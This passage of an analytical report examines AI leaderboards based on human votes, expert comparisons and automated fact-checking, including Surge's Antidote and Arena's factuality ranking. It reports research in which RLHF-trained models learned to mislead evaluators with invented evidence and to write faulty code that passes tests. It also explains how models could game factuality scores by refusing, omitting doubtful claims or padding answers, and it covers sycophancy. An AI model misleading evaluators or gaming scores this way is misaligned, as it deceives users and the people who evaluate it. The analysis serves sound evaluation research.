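Some groups differed more. In 32,535 battles over coding tasks, all four Claude 4.5 models scored noticeably higher with software engineers than with everyone else. The engineers may have spotted faults that others missed. Their requests may also have mattered, since they wrote more about infrastructure and security, while others asked more about AI models and data tools. As with Arena Expert, we can't tell from the votes how much of the gap comes from better judgment and how much from different questions.

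The study does offer better evidence than Arena about which users ask which questions. Healthcare professionals sent only 11% of the health prompts on Scale's platform, and fewer than 3% of those about sleep and fatigue. If Arena's visitors are similar, its medical ranking mostly reflects the votes of patients and other laypeople. Professionals also asked harder questions in their own fields. The classifier rated 61% of medical professionals' health prompts and 51% of legal professionals' legal prompts as highly difficult.

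### A 60-day delay and no answer key

Scale promises never to give outsiders the votes behind the ranking, and to wait at least 60 days before it shares similar data. Gu presents this as a way to stop developers from tuning models to the leaderboard. The delay keeps developers from training on this month's topics. But people's preference for long, well-formatted answers will hardly change in two months, so a developer who buys older conversations can still learn what wins votes. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena conversations roughly doubled a model's win rate on similar prompts.

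Showdown doesn't check whether an answer is correct. Unlike SEAL's raters, its voters don't have to run code, look up claims or give reasons. Scale seems to treat the votes as a measure of popularity. *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards* (Liu, 2025) explains the company's six awards, of which Showdown decided only "People's Favorites" and test scores decided the rest.

Scale knows its contributors' professions, so it could have combined its two designs with modest effort. Doctors could have re-judged 500 medical battles, as specialists could do for Arena Expert. With three doctors per battle and ten minutes per judgment, this would have taken about 250 hours and given a direct estimate of d for ordinary users.

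## Surge's Antidote: experts grading answers to questions they once had

Surge AI, which like Scale sells human feedback to AI developers, began using expert comparisons after Scale had largely stopped. It launched its leaderboard, Antidote, on 21 May 2026, according to its *Blog*. Raters bring questions from their own past, such as a bug they were stuck on or a high-stakes decision. They choose between two models' answers, often already knowing the outcome.

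That knowledge should raise the detection rate d, and it saves the rater some research. An engineer who spent a day last month finding the cause of a crash can quickly see whether an answer points to the right line of code.

According to Surge AI, the raters are lawyers, doctors, senior engineers and other experts who grade answers in their own fields. They read each answer in full, open its citations and run its code, and may spend hours on a single response. They also mark down flattery, such as, in Surge's example, a model calling the first draft of an essay written in 15 minutes a masterpiece.

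Besides correctness, however, Surge wants raters to reward "taste", such as the elegance of a proof or the right tone for an apology, because many questions have no single right answer. Their verdicts are still preferences, as they were on Scale's coding board.

Hindsight also has limits. A lawyer who settled a dispute knows what the settlement cost, but not what a trial would have cost. If one answer recommends settling and the other going to court, the lawyer may prefer the one that matches what they did. Luck also affects outcomes, so sensible advice can look bad a month later.

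### Scores without a published method

Surge AI's *Antidote* (2026) ranked 23 models at launch, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 1100 points. By November, it listed 47 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1099 points, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1091, but Fable 5's 95% range overlapped those of the next six models. Nova 2 Pro came last with 819. If the points follow the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 would win about 83% of comparisons with Nova 2 Pro and 51% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

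Surge has not published how many raters, prompts or comparisons it used to produce these scores, or how it calculates them. It also does not say how many raters judge each pair, how often they agree, or whether it hides the models' names from them. Surge published three examples with the launch ranking, each showing both answers and the rater's reasons, but has not released the rest of the data.

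On the launch ranking, the margins of error ran from 9.5 to 16 points either way. The formula that fitted Scale's early results turns these into a rough estimate of 34,000 comparisons in all. They would take 5,700 hours at ten minutes each, or 34,000 hours at an hour each, which is a year of full-time work for 17 people. Surge may have paid for that much work. But most comparisons may take far less time than the "hours" in its announcement, or Surge may count several raters' verdicts on the same pair separately.

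### Two answers about dopamine receptors

In one published example, a rater had asked how to repair or increase dopamine receptors, the proteins through which brain cells respond to dopamine. The rater wanted both scientific evidence and plausible theories.

The losing answer recommended drugs, lifestyle changes and supplements, with research citations throughout and a closing table that graded the evidence. The rater opened the links and found irrelevant articles. They also objected to the advice, including the suggestion of methylphenidate (Ritalin), which they thought would flood the brain with dopamine and make the receptors less sensitive. The rater noted that the citations made this answer look more authoritative at first glance.

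On Surge's Antidote, graders opened the citations, so irrelevant ones counted against an answer. On Search Arena, irrelevant citations were associated with about as many extra votes as supporting ones.

The winning answer has no links. It separates findings in humans from findings in animals and includes the caveat that measuring receptor density in living people requires a PET scan. But it gives precise figures without a source, such as a drop of about 5 to 8% in the availability of some receptors after one night without sleep. Such an answer gives raters no citations to check, so a model could do better by leaving out its sources than by citing bad ones.

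Surge's announcement exaggerates the difference between the two answers. It calls the losing answer "entirely wrong", but the rater wrote only that the winner was "far more accurate". The two answers share much of their advice, including exercise, sleep, magnesium and omega-3 fats, and both warn against long-term stimulant use.

In the second example, about where to live near Latham, New York, the rater lived in the area and noticed that most of the restaurants in one answer did not exist and most of the driving distances were wrong. The rater needed local knowledge to catch these errors, but no professional training.

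The third example was about Maryland law on "super safeties", a type of gun trigger. One model took the term to mean insurance and invented a court case. The winner replied that Maryland law had no such term, then guessed that the user meant gun laws, without mentioning the trigger. An answer can therefore win on Antidote by being better than its rival without being right.

In all three examples, the winning and losing answers are both long and use headings and bullet points. The examples show raters catching false statements, but they don't show raters choosing a plain true answer over a polished false one, which is a harder test.

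### An audit of 500 Arena votes

Surge AI presents Antidote as a cure for Arena's faults, and its main figure for those faults comes from its own audit. In a December 2025 post titled "LMArena is a cancer on AI", Surge reported that it had analysed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

The post describes two of these votes. In one, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* at Dorothy's first sight of the Emerald City, although she says it on arriving in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches and the round one about 64, so a voter could have found the mistake with a quick calculation.

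These are clear cases of pleasing but wrong answers winning votes, though they do not show how common such votes are. Surge does not link to the data or explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them, whether the judges knew which answer had won, or how often two judges agreed.

The figure is odd because two people choosing at random between two answers would disagree half the time. If Surge looked only at votes with a winner, Arena's voters did slightly worse than chance by its standard. Other re-judgments found much more agreement. Experts sided with the original voter in 68% of Search Arena battles, excluding ties, and programmers did so in 80 to 86% of BigCodeArena's comparisons. Surge may have picked contentious votes or counted ties as disagreements. More than a quarter of the Arena votes that Jung and colleagues studied were "tie" or "both bad", so how Surge treated ties could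 change the result considerably.

Surge's heading for this result is "52% Wrong", but a reader can disagree with a vote without finding an error in the winning answer, as when two careful readers prefer different poems. Surge does not report how often a false answer beat a true one, so the figure gives no estimate of d.

Surge also asserts, without giving a measurement, that Arena's users vote after two seconds. All these claims help its business, since it sells the careful human judgment it accuses Arena of lacking. Like Scale, it works for developers whose models it ranks. Its blog describes projects for Anthropic and Meta, among others. Nothing in the ranking suggests favouritism. At launch, Google's models took the first two places, and Anthropic's best came fourth.

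### Planted errors, crowd workers and graduates

Independent research gives a better idea of how well careful raters resist polished but false answers. In an early study, *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), GPT-4 wrote twelve answers to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, and others contained spelling mistakes, bad grammar, or factual errors ranging from one wrong name or number to several absurd claims. Each kind came in a version of about 100 words and one of about 50.

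The major errors were obvious. For example, when asked how to deal with stress, one version recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Two groups compared the versions in pairs. The first was 377 crowd workers with good records on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had to wait at least 20 seconds before answering. The second was 20 "experts", who each held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country and took about two minutes per comparison. Wu and Aji then calculated an Elo rating for each version.

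These ratings give a rough value for d. In the toy model, when the answers are equally polished, d = 2P − 1, where P is the correct answer's win rate. The table uses this formula for the long versions.

| Errors in the false answer | Correct answer's lead, crowd | Implied d, crowd | Correct answer's lead, experts | Implied d, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor | 17 points | 5% | 25 points | 7% |
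| About three minor | 59 points | 17% | 138 points | 38% |
| About three major | 66 points | 19% | 270 points | 65% |

The experts did much better than the crowd on major errors, but hardly better on a single minor one. Both groups also favored length. Among correct answers, the crowd rated the long version 121 points above the short one, and the experts rated it 133 points above.

The crowd rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, 1025 to 970, so the false answer would win about 58% of the time. The experts rated the correct answers higher, 1029 to 892, so the false answer would win only about 31% of the time.

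The experts' ratings are imprecise because each version appeared in only about 33 of their 200 comparisons. Of the leads above in the experts' ratings, only the 270-point lead is clearly larger than chance would produce. The study also does not separate the effects of expertise from those of time or motivation. The questions required no special knowledge, and these experts were well-educated readers, not specialists like the pharmacologist or lawyer Antidote might recruit.

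Wu and Aji also asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, but this did not help the crowd. On accuracy, the crowd gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with major errors a rating of 955. Telling raters to consider accuracy seems to achieve little if they do not check anything.

### Professionals with an hour per comparison

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Antidote's conditions, and its method is much better documented. Its tasks come from professionals in 44 occupations, who have an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by a human professional. They averaged more than an hour per comparison and explained their choices in writing.

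Even so, two professional graders agreed only 71% of the time, so some of the 52% in Surge's audit may be ordinary disagreement.

If every pair had one right verdict and graders made mistakes independently, an agreement rate of 71% would mean that each grader is right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three about 92%. But adding graders does not help if an elegant layout misleads all three in the same way.

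Appearance did affect the results. In hour-long blind reviews, professionals judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest share among the seven models tested. Claude did best on looks, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5, which ranked lower, did best on accuracy, such as correct calculations.

This may be reasonable, because layout matters in a slide deck for a client. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and graders most often rejected its work for formatting errors. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check both correctness and layout, the squares disappeared, and with some further changes to the set-up, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The researchers did not separate the effect of better formatting from that of fewer mistakes.

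GDPval does not give a value for d either. It compared the models' accuracy using the graders' written reasons, which include only the errors graders noticed. The blinding was also imperfect, since Grok sometimes named itself and Claude often wrote in the first person.

To avoid the expense of professional graders, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) later used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval tasks. The model agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%, which is about how often GDPval's graders agreed with one another. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 84%. A model is far cheaper than a professional, but it may share the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in LLM judges.

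### Models trained to convince

Wu and Aji planted errors without choosing ones that people would miss, but a model trained on human approval can learn to make errors that people miss. Wen and colleagues (2024) studied this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model by rewarding answers that people are likely to approve of.

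The researchers used reading-comprehension questions and programming problems with known correct answers, and gave evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programs. The models learned to defend wrong answers to the reading questions with invented or selective evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

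So d can fall for the same group of raters as developers train models on the judgments of similar people, even if the raters remain just as careful. Antidote's use of hindsight may offer some protection, because a persuasive argument does not change what fixed the bug. More time may also help, but this experiment limited evaluators' time, so it does not show how much several hours would have helped them.

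### Antidote's ranking and good writing

Surge's other leaderboards hint that style still affects scores on Antidote. Surge AI's *Benchmarks* includes Hemingway-bench, on which professional writers judge creative, business and everyday writing, and DAYJOB: Healthcare, which tests whether AI agents can complete long medical and administrative tasks. The table shows the eight highest-ranked models on Antidote that appear on all three boards.

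| Model | Antidote | Hemingway-bench | DAYJOB: Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1099 | 1110 | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1091 | 1073 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1087 | 1093 | 2.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 1077 | 1069 | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1075 | 1105 | 2.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 1067 | 1053 | 4.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1065 | 1095 | 31.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1055 | 1047 | 22.0% |

On the full leaderboards, seven of Antidote's top eight models are also in Hemingway-bench's top eight. The models rank differently on healthcare. Claude Fable 5.1 scored almost three times as high as Fable 5 on healthcare but 34 points lower on Antidote.

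There are innocent explanations. Answering everyday questions well may depend more on clear writing than on the ability to finish a long task, and Surge ran some models at different levels of effort on different boards. The same people may also rate for both Antidote and Hemingway-bench. Surge has not published an estimate of how much length and formatting sway Antidote's raters, like the one Arena makes for its voters. Such an estimate would help settle the matter.

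### The price of an expert's attention

Careful comparison takes a lot of labour. For each model in GDPval, OpenAI collected three answers to each of the 220 tasks and had three people grade each answer. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model and nearly 14,000 for all seven models, and each comparison took more than an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues list cost among the study's limitations. They offer a cheaper automated grader but still recommend human grading, because the automated grader agrees with human experts only 66% of the time.

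Antidote also seems slow to add new models. In mid-November 2026, several of Surge's other boards already included GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, but Antidote and Hemingway-bench, the two that rank models by experts' comparisons, had none of them. Surge has not explained the gap, but collecting enough expert verdicts may take longer than running an automatic test.

The prompts are questions from real life, which is an advantage over invented test questions, but they come from a particular group of people. Doctors, lawyers and engineers probably ask few questions like those of a teenager doing homework or of someone in distress, when flattery could do the most harm. Questions whose outcome the rater already knows may also differ from those that people are still struggling with. Surge has not published the raters' countries or ages, or the mix of topics, so outsiders cannot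 judge how representative the "everyday" questions are.

At launch, Surge promised to extend the method within months to agents, business tasks, medicine, law and engineering. In November, its benchmarks page still listed only the everyday edition of Antidote. Surge had instead built the DAYJOB series for professional work. On the series' tax leaderboard, an attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on a written list of criteria, and the best model passed 10.8% of the time. Like Scale, Surge has so far used comparisons for everyday answers and writing, and written criteria for at least some of its professional tests.

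## Arena's factuality ranking: checked claims combined with votes

Surge pays experts to notice false statements. In July 2026, Arena instead kept its existing voters and had AI agents fact-check a sample of the answers afterwards. In the resulting factuality ranking, votes make up 75% of a model's score and checked claims make up 25%, a share Arena calls the factuality weight.

Unlike style control, the check tests for errors directly, and a false answer can lose points even when the detection rate d is zero. Arena says it is starting with facts because people increasingly ask models about subjects they do not know, and because models are becoming better than people at checking claims.

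### How Arena scores the facts in a battle

Arena randomly samples battles from its text and search leaderboards. Its system breaks each answer into atomic claims, statements that can each be true or false on their own, and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. For example, it would keep a claim about the president's age but not a claim that the president is doing a good job. It also skips details of fictional stories.

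Search agents then look for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these estimates against a set of claims with verified labels, so about 70% of claims rated 0.7 should be true. If an answer makes four claims with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, its mean truth is 0.80.

The difference between the two answers' means determines the factuality outcome of the battle:

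factuality outcome for A = sigmoid((mean truth of A − mean truth of B)/τ),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal means give 0.5, which is a tie. The further A is ahead, the closer the outcome comes to 1, a clear win. The constant τ sets how big a difference has to be before it counts as a clear win.

Some answers, such as poems and refusals, contain nothing to check. Arena has separate rules for them.

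| Which answers make checkable claims | Factuality outcome |
|---|---|
| Both | The formula above |
| Only one, and its claims are true on balance | Tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false on balance | Loss for the answer that made them |
| Neither | None; the vote still counts as usual |

An answer that makes no claims can therefore never lose on factuality, and it wins only if its rival is mostly wrong. An informative answer whose claims are all true can only tie with a refusal. "On balance" presumably means a mean truth score above 0.5. If so, an answer whose claims average 0.6 also ties with a refusal, although it would lose badly to a rival that made one well-supported claim.

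### Combining facts with votes

Arena then finds the ratings that minimise

(1 − w) × vote loss + w × factuality loss + a small penalty,

where w is the factuality weight. Each loss measures how badly the ratings predict one kind of outcome, and both use the Bradley–Terry formula. The penalty discourages extreme ratings.

With only two models, model A's fitted win rate is the weighted average of its vote share and its factuality outcome, if each loss is averaged over its own battles and the penalty is negligible. The averaging matters because votes far outnumber audits. If Arena summed the losses instead, 130,000 audited battles would have less than 1% of the influence on a leaderboard with nine million votes, even with w at 25%.

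In an invented example, model A wins 65% of votes against model B, but A's claims have a mean truth of 0.80 and B's have 0.95. If this gap is the same in every battle and τ is 0.1, A's factuality outcome is sigmoid(−1.5), or 0.18. At the standard weight, A's fitted win rate is 0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 18%, or 53%.

| Factuality weight (w) | A's fitted win rate | A's rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | +108 points |
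| 10% | 60% | +73 points |
| 25% | 53% | +23 points |
| 32% | 50% | 0 points |
| 50% | 42% | −59 points |
| 100% | 18% | −261 points |

The check costs A most of its lead, but A stays ahead until w passes 32%.

The same calculation applies to the toy model's polished false answer, which won 63% of votes when one voter in ten spotted the error. Suppose one of its five claims is false, all five of its rival's are true, and the agents are certain about each. The gap in mean truth is then 0.2 and the factuality outcome is 0.12. The fitted win rate falls to 50%, so the check cancels the advantage of polish even though the voters behave as before.

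### Whether an unfactual model can still come first

Arena states that at a weight of 25%, models that are not factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". The formula alone does not guarantee this, since in the first example A makes four times as many false claims as B and still ranks above it.

At this weight and with τ at 0.1, a model whose mean truth is 5 percentage points lower than its rival's needs a lead of about 28 rating points from votes to stay ahead. With a gap of 15 percentage points, it needs about 75. A model that lost every factuality battle outright would still stay ahead if its lead from votes exceeded 120 points, which means winning two thirds of the votes.

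Leads of that size do not occur at the top of the text leaderboard. On Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026, the first model was only 7 points ahead of the second and 34 ahead of the fifteenth. With τ at 0.1, the leader would fall behind the second model if its mean truth were about 1.2 percentage points lower, and behind the fifteenth if it were about 6 percentage points lower. Arena's statement is probably right for now because so many models are nearly equal in votes, but it would be wrong if one model became far more popular than the rest.

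The real τ is probably well below 0.1, which would make the check stricter. Arena sets τ so that factuality outcomes vary as much as votes do. Most votes are all or nothing, with 72.5% of those that Jung and colleagues analysed going to one model or the other. To vary as much, factuality outcomes must typically be near 0.07 or 0.93. With τ at 0.1, that would require a gap of about 25 percentage points between the two answers, which is unlikely to be typical when most claims are true.

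If τ were 0.03, A's factuality outcome in the first example would be below 0.01, and A would trail B by about 8 points at the standard weight. However, the gap between real models varies from battle to battle. A would sometimes give the more accurate answer, and those wins would bring its average outcome closer to a tie.

Chance also affects which model ranks first. If Arena had spread its audited text battles evenly over 400 models, each model would have about 500 battles with something to check. The formula that fitted Scale's early results then gives a margin of error of about 31 points for a score based only on factuality. A quarter of that, about 8 points, would carry over into the combined score, which is more than the gap between first and second place in November.

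One report, from an unreliable source, suggests that the ranking's leader need not be the most factual model. *Chatbot Arena Launches Factuality Leaderboard with Claude Opus 5 Taking Top Spot*, an unsigned Daily News summary, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first with factuality switched on. The summary is unreliable because it also describes an adjustable weight on the leaderboard, which Arena's help page rules out. According to The Decoder, factual accuracy remained a weak spot for Opus 5 on AA-Omniscience, a separate test of models' knowledge. Opus 5 did better on that test than Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Claude Fable 5, and it answered more often when it was uncertain. Both reports could be true, since a well-liked model needs only adequate factuality to lead Arena's ranking.

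### What the agents found

The agents labelled more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles.

| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Audited battles | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Labelled claims | more than 1.3 million | more than 700,000 |
| Battles with at least one checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Claims that were true | 87% | 89% |

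Even at these rates, many answers contain an error. If an answer made five claims and each had an independent 13% chance of being false, about half of such answers would include at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in answers on difficult subjects.

Accuracy is similar with and without web access in these figures, but the two columns cover different questions. Arena automatically sends Search Arena the prompts that are likely to need the web, so the search models get more questions about recent events.

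Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's score from votes and its score from facts. This fits the finding of Findeis and colleagues that voters slightly favour factually correct answers. Errors in the agents' labels may explain part of the weakness, since they would lower the correlation even if voters cared about facts. Arena's own explanation is that long answers full of facts look comprehensive but introduce mistakes, while uninformative refusals contain no mistakes but lose votes.

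As Arena raised the factuality weight, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. Most open models also fell, but Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hunyuan Hy3 did not.

Arena found that most of the models that led on votes lost points as the weight on factuality rose. A model can lose points this way and still be at least as factual as average, because when two measures are only weakly related, the models at the top of one are usually closer to the middle on the other. Claude and Gemini models had more room to fall than OpenAI's because they ranked higher on votes. No OpenAI model was in the top 15 on votes in November.

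The trends over time don't have this problem because they compare factuality scores alone. OpenAI was the only developer whose flagship models became steadily more factual. Anthropic's and Google's stayed at about the same level over the past year. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was the most factual Opus model before version 4.8. Muse Spark 1.1 was much more factual than the original Muse Spark, though still behind other leading models.

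Grok's history is the most relevant to pleasing but wrong answers. Arena found that Grok 4 was solidly factual, the Grok 4.1 series was much less so, and later versions recovered. Grok 4.1 also did worse than Grok 4 on Arena's expert prompts. Both results are consistent with a model winning general votes through a pleasing manner, but Arena did not measure Grok 4.1's manner.

Arena found that the Gemini 2.5 models were still Google's most factual, but Google DeepMind (2025) reported that in its own test, Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that need a web search and 35% fewer on questions answered from memory. Both results could be right, because a newer model may answer more set questions correctly and still make more false claims in conversation, for example by volunteering more detail.

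Claims about mathematics were the most accurate and claims about law and government the least, though the differences between subjects were small. The mathematics result covers only claims that an agent can check on the web, such as the statement of a theorem, so it does not show that the models' own calculations or proofs were correct.

### Harmful errors and missing facts

Mean truth gives every claim equal weight. Suppose two answers about a medicine each make ten claims. One gets the medicine's launch year wrong, and the other gives a maximum daily dose ten times too high. If the agents are certain about every claim, both answers have a mean truth of 0.9. The vote might separate them, but only if the voter knows the correct dose.

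Arena's choice of τ probably makes the scoring strict, which makes this worse. One wrong launch year in an answer of five claims lowers the answer's mean truth by 20 percentage points, which would turn a tie with a flawless rival into an almost complete loss. Arena's help page *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) concedes that the check is "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people, and gives this as a reason for keeping the weight at 25%. But a low weight reduces the penalty for a dangerous dose just as much as the penalty for a wrong date. Arena could instead have the agents rate how much harm each error might do, though those ratings would need checking too.

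The check also misses what an answer leaves out. An answer about a medicine can omit a dangerous interaction with alcohol even if every claim it makes is true. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) describes a way to look for such gaps. It used language models to list the important facts, or "nuggets", that a good answer should contain, and scored about 7,000 Search Arena battles by how well the answers covered them. The scores correlated significantly with votes, so voters seem to reward coverage to some extent. Arena could use a similar list to penalize omissions, but someone would have to decide which facts matter.

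Bad advice can also go undetected because it may make no checkable claim, as in "Put all your savings into your friend's restaurant." The agents would catch a false statement about the restaurant's accounts only if the accounts were on the web. They also do not test whether a program runs. Arena acknowledges that factuality is only one kind of correctness.

### Flattery and agreement

Most flattery contains no checkable claims. If a model calls a dull poem "stunning", Arena's system skips the remark because it is an opinion. When neither answer makes a checkable claim, the battle is left out of the factuality loss and affects the ranking only through the vote.

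Siding with users is a larger problem than praising them, because it seems to win more votes. The factuality check should catch some of these cases. If a user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and the model agrees, the model has made a false claim. Arena's definition of factuality includes implied claims, so even a plain "yes, you're right" could count as false.

But Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the strongest pull towards agreement on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, and a search agent cannot verify a claim such as "Your sister was being selfish." The factuality ranking therefore does little to reduce sycophancy's advantage where it was measured to be largest.

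The factuality ranking does better against confident style. A precise, confident sentence is easier to extract and check than a vague one, so a model that invents exact figures risks a lower score. Arena says the factuality score is meant to capture the harm of "confident misstatements". However, a model could respond by becoming vaguer. "The tower is more than 300 metres tall" is safer than an exact height, and a sentence too ambiguous to check doesn't lower the factuality score.

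### Saying less and adding safe facts

A model can raise its mean truth by leaving out the claims that are least likely to be right. Suppose it could make four relevant claims, with a 99%, 95%, 85% and 70% chance of being right. An answer with all four has a mean truth of 0.87, and an answer with only the first has 0.99. With τ at 0.1, the short answer has a factuality outcome of 0.76 against the full one. At the standard weight, the short answer would tie with the full one if it got just 41% of the votes.

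A model can also gain by refusing to answer. In the first example, A's factuality outcome against B was 0.18, but a refusal would have counted as a tie. A could therefore refuse every question and still gain overall, provided its vote share fell by less than about 11 percentage points. In practice, refusing everything would lower its vote share by far more. Refusing only the hardest factual questions might not, and that could be good behaviour if the model would otherwise have guessed.

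Research on training models for accuracy shows this incentive is real. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common failure in which a model learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites earlier studies in which scoring answers only by their share of true claims favoured short, less detailed ones.

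Padding an answer with well-known facts can also raise its score. If one of an answer's four claims is false, its mean truth is about 0.75. Adding six well-known facts raises the mean to 0.90 without correcting the error. Since voters tend to prefer longer answers, padding could raise both the claim-checking and voting parts of the score.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports a similar result from training a model only to increase the share of its claims that were true. That share rose by 24.7 percentage points, and the model also made more supported claims. But it won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model, and the paper suggests that some of the added facts may have been less relevant. A model also rewarded for relevance won 54.4% of comparisons and kept almost all of the gain in accuracy.

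This result supports Arena's decision to combine facts with votes, because votes can penalise irrelevant or unhelpful answers. Arena makes the same argument, pointing out that the easiest way never to be wrong is to claim nothing. It says most people would prefer a helpful answer that is 90% true to a nearly empty one that is 100% true, unless the stakes were extremely high. It expects votes to lower the ranking of models that avoid making claims.

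The argument is sound for models that refuse constantly, but votes are a weaker safeguard against selective silence and padding. A voter who sees a short, confident answer does not know what it omits. Arena could reveal both by publishing each model's average number of claims and abstention rate. Those figures would also help explain why OpenAI's models rose, which may be because they have more factual knowledge or because they include fewer doubtful details.

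### When the checking agents are wrong

Software can check facts well, but its accuracy depends on how it is set up. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI annotators with fact-checking tools judged long factual answers correctly more often than human annotators did. However, even without those tools, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 63% to 78% after changes to its instructions and to how its replies were parsed.

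Automatic checkers seem to be more reliable when they approve a claim than when they reject it. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators reviewed a sample of 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on only about four claims in five. Among those, they confirmed 97% of the claims that a method called VeriScore had labelled supported, but only 65% of those it had labelled unsupported.

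If Arena's agents made errors at the same rates as VeriScore, the share of true claims in Text Arena would be only slightly higher than Arena reported, at 89% instead of 87%. But about a third of the claims marked false would be true, and each of those mistakes could make a model lose a battle. The comparison is rough, because VeriScore is a different system and "unsupported" can simply mean that it found no evidence.

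False alarms are probably most common for specialised claims that are correct but hard to confirm on the web. A model that gives an expert an obscure but accurate detail could lose to one that repeats common knowledge. Calibration makes the probabilities right on average, but they can still be too low for a particular subject or a particular model's writing style.

Calibration also depends on good labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) examined datasets used to test fact-checking models and found 159 ambiguous examples and others that were mislabeled. Arena describes its calibration set as high-quality, but its announcement doesn't give the set's size or an error rate.

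Agents can also misjudge claims because facts change. Arena's help page gives "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall" as an example of incorrect information, but the tower has been that height since 2022, when a new antenna added six metres. An agent that relied on an older page would make the same mistake. An agent that checks an old conversation against today's web can also mark an answer wrong that was right when the user read it.

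The announcement also doesn't name the models behind the search agents. A model may miss errors that it would make itself, and Arena has found that LLM judges pick their own answers 70% more often than people pick them. That finding is about preferences, and an agent that has to find evidence may be less biased. Still, if most of the agents ran on one developer's model, that developer's models could look more factual than they are.

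### An optional ranking without an outside audit

The factuality ranking seems to have remained optional. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates its launch to 14 July and records no change to its status in entries up to 27 October, nor does Arena's separate log of leaderboard changes, which runs to 26 October. To see the ranking, a visitor must open the leaderboard's filters, choose "Corrections" and select "Factuality". The weight is fixed at 25%, although Arena's method would allow other weights and its announcement charts how scores change with them.

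Style control is much more prominent than the factuality ranking because it has been part of the default ranking since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). The scores that most visitors see therefore correct for length and formatting but do not penalize false claims. A developer who wants a high default score still has little reason to give up popularity for accuracy.

Arena did all the measurement for the factuality ranking itself, and nobody outside Arena appears to have published a test of it. In December 2025 Arena released Arena-Rank, the software that calculates its leaderboard, so outsiders can repeat the statistical analysis when they have the data. For factuality, they would also need the claims and their labels, but the announcement includes only a viewer with a sample.

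A small audit could be useful. Specialists could check 500 randomly chosen claims that the agents had marked true and 500 they had marked false, without seeing those labels. At ten minutes a claim, this would take about 170 hours. The auditors could then compare false alarms across developers and subjects, and recalculate the ranking with the corrected error rates.

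## The FACTS Leaderboard: scoring without votes

The FACTS Leaderboard, which Google launched in December 2025, uses no votes, whereas Arena's factuality ranking still takes three quarters of a model's score from them. On FACTS, models answer fixed questions, an LLM judge marks each answer right or wrong, and the score is the percentage right. Polished writing can therefore help a false answer only if it leads the judge to mark that answer right.

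Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe four parts.

| Part | The model's task | What the judge checks the answer against | Judge | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | Answer a question about an image | A list of facts written by people | Not named | 46.9% |
| Parametric | Answer from memory | A short reference answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4% |
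| Search | Answer using a search engine | A short reference answer | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.8% |
| Grounding | Write a long answer from a supplied document | The document | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | 74.2% |

### How the four parts work

For the image questions, annotators listed the relevant facts and marked some as essential. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. One model's description of an alphabet mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's signature.

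Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8%. GPT-5 covered the essential facts less often (59.9%) but avoided contradictions more often (64.7%).

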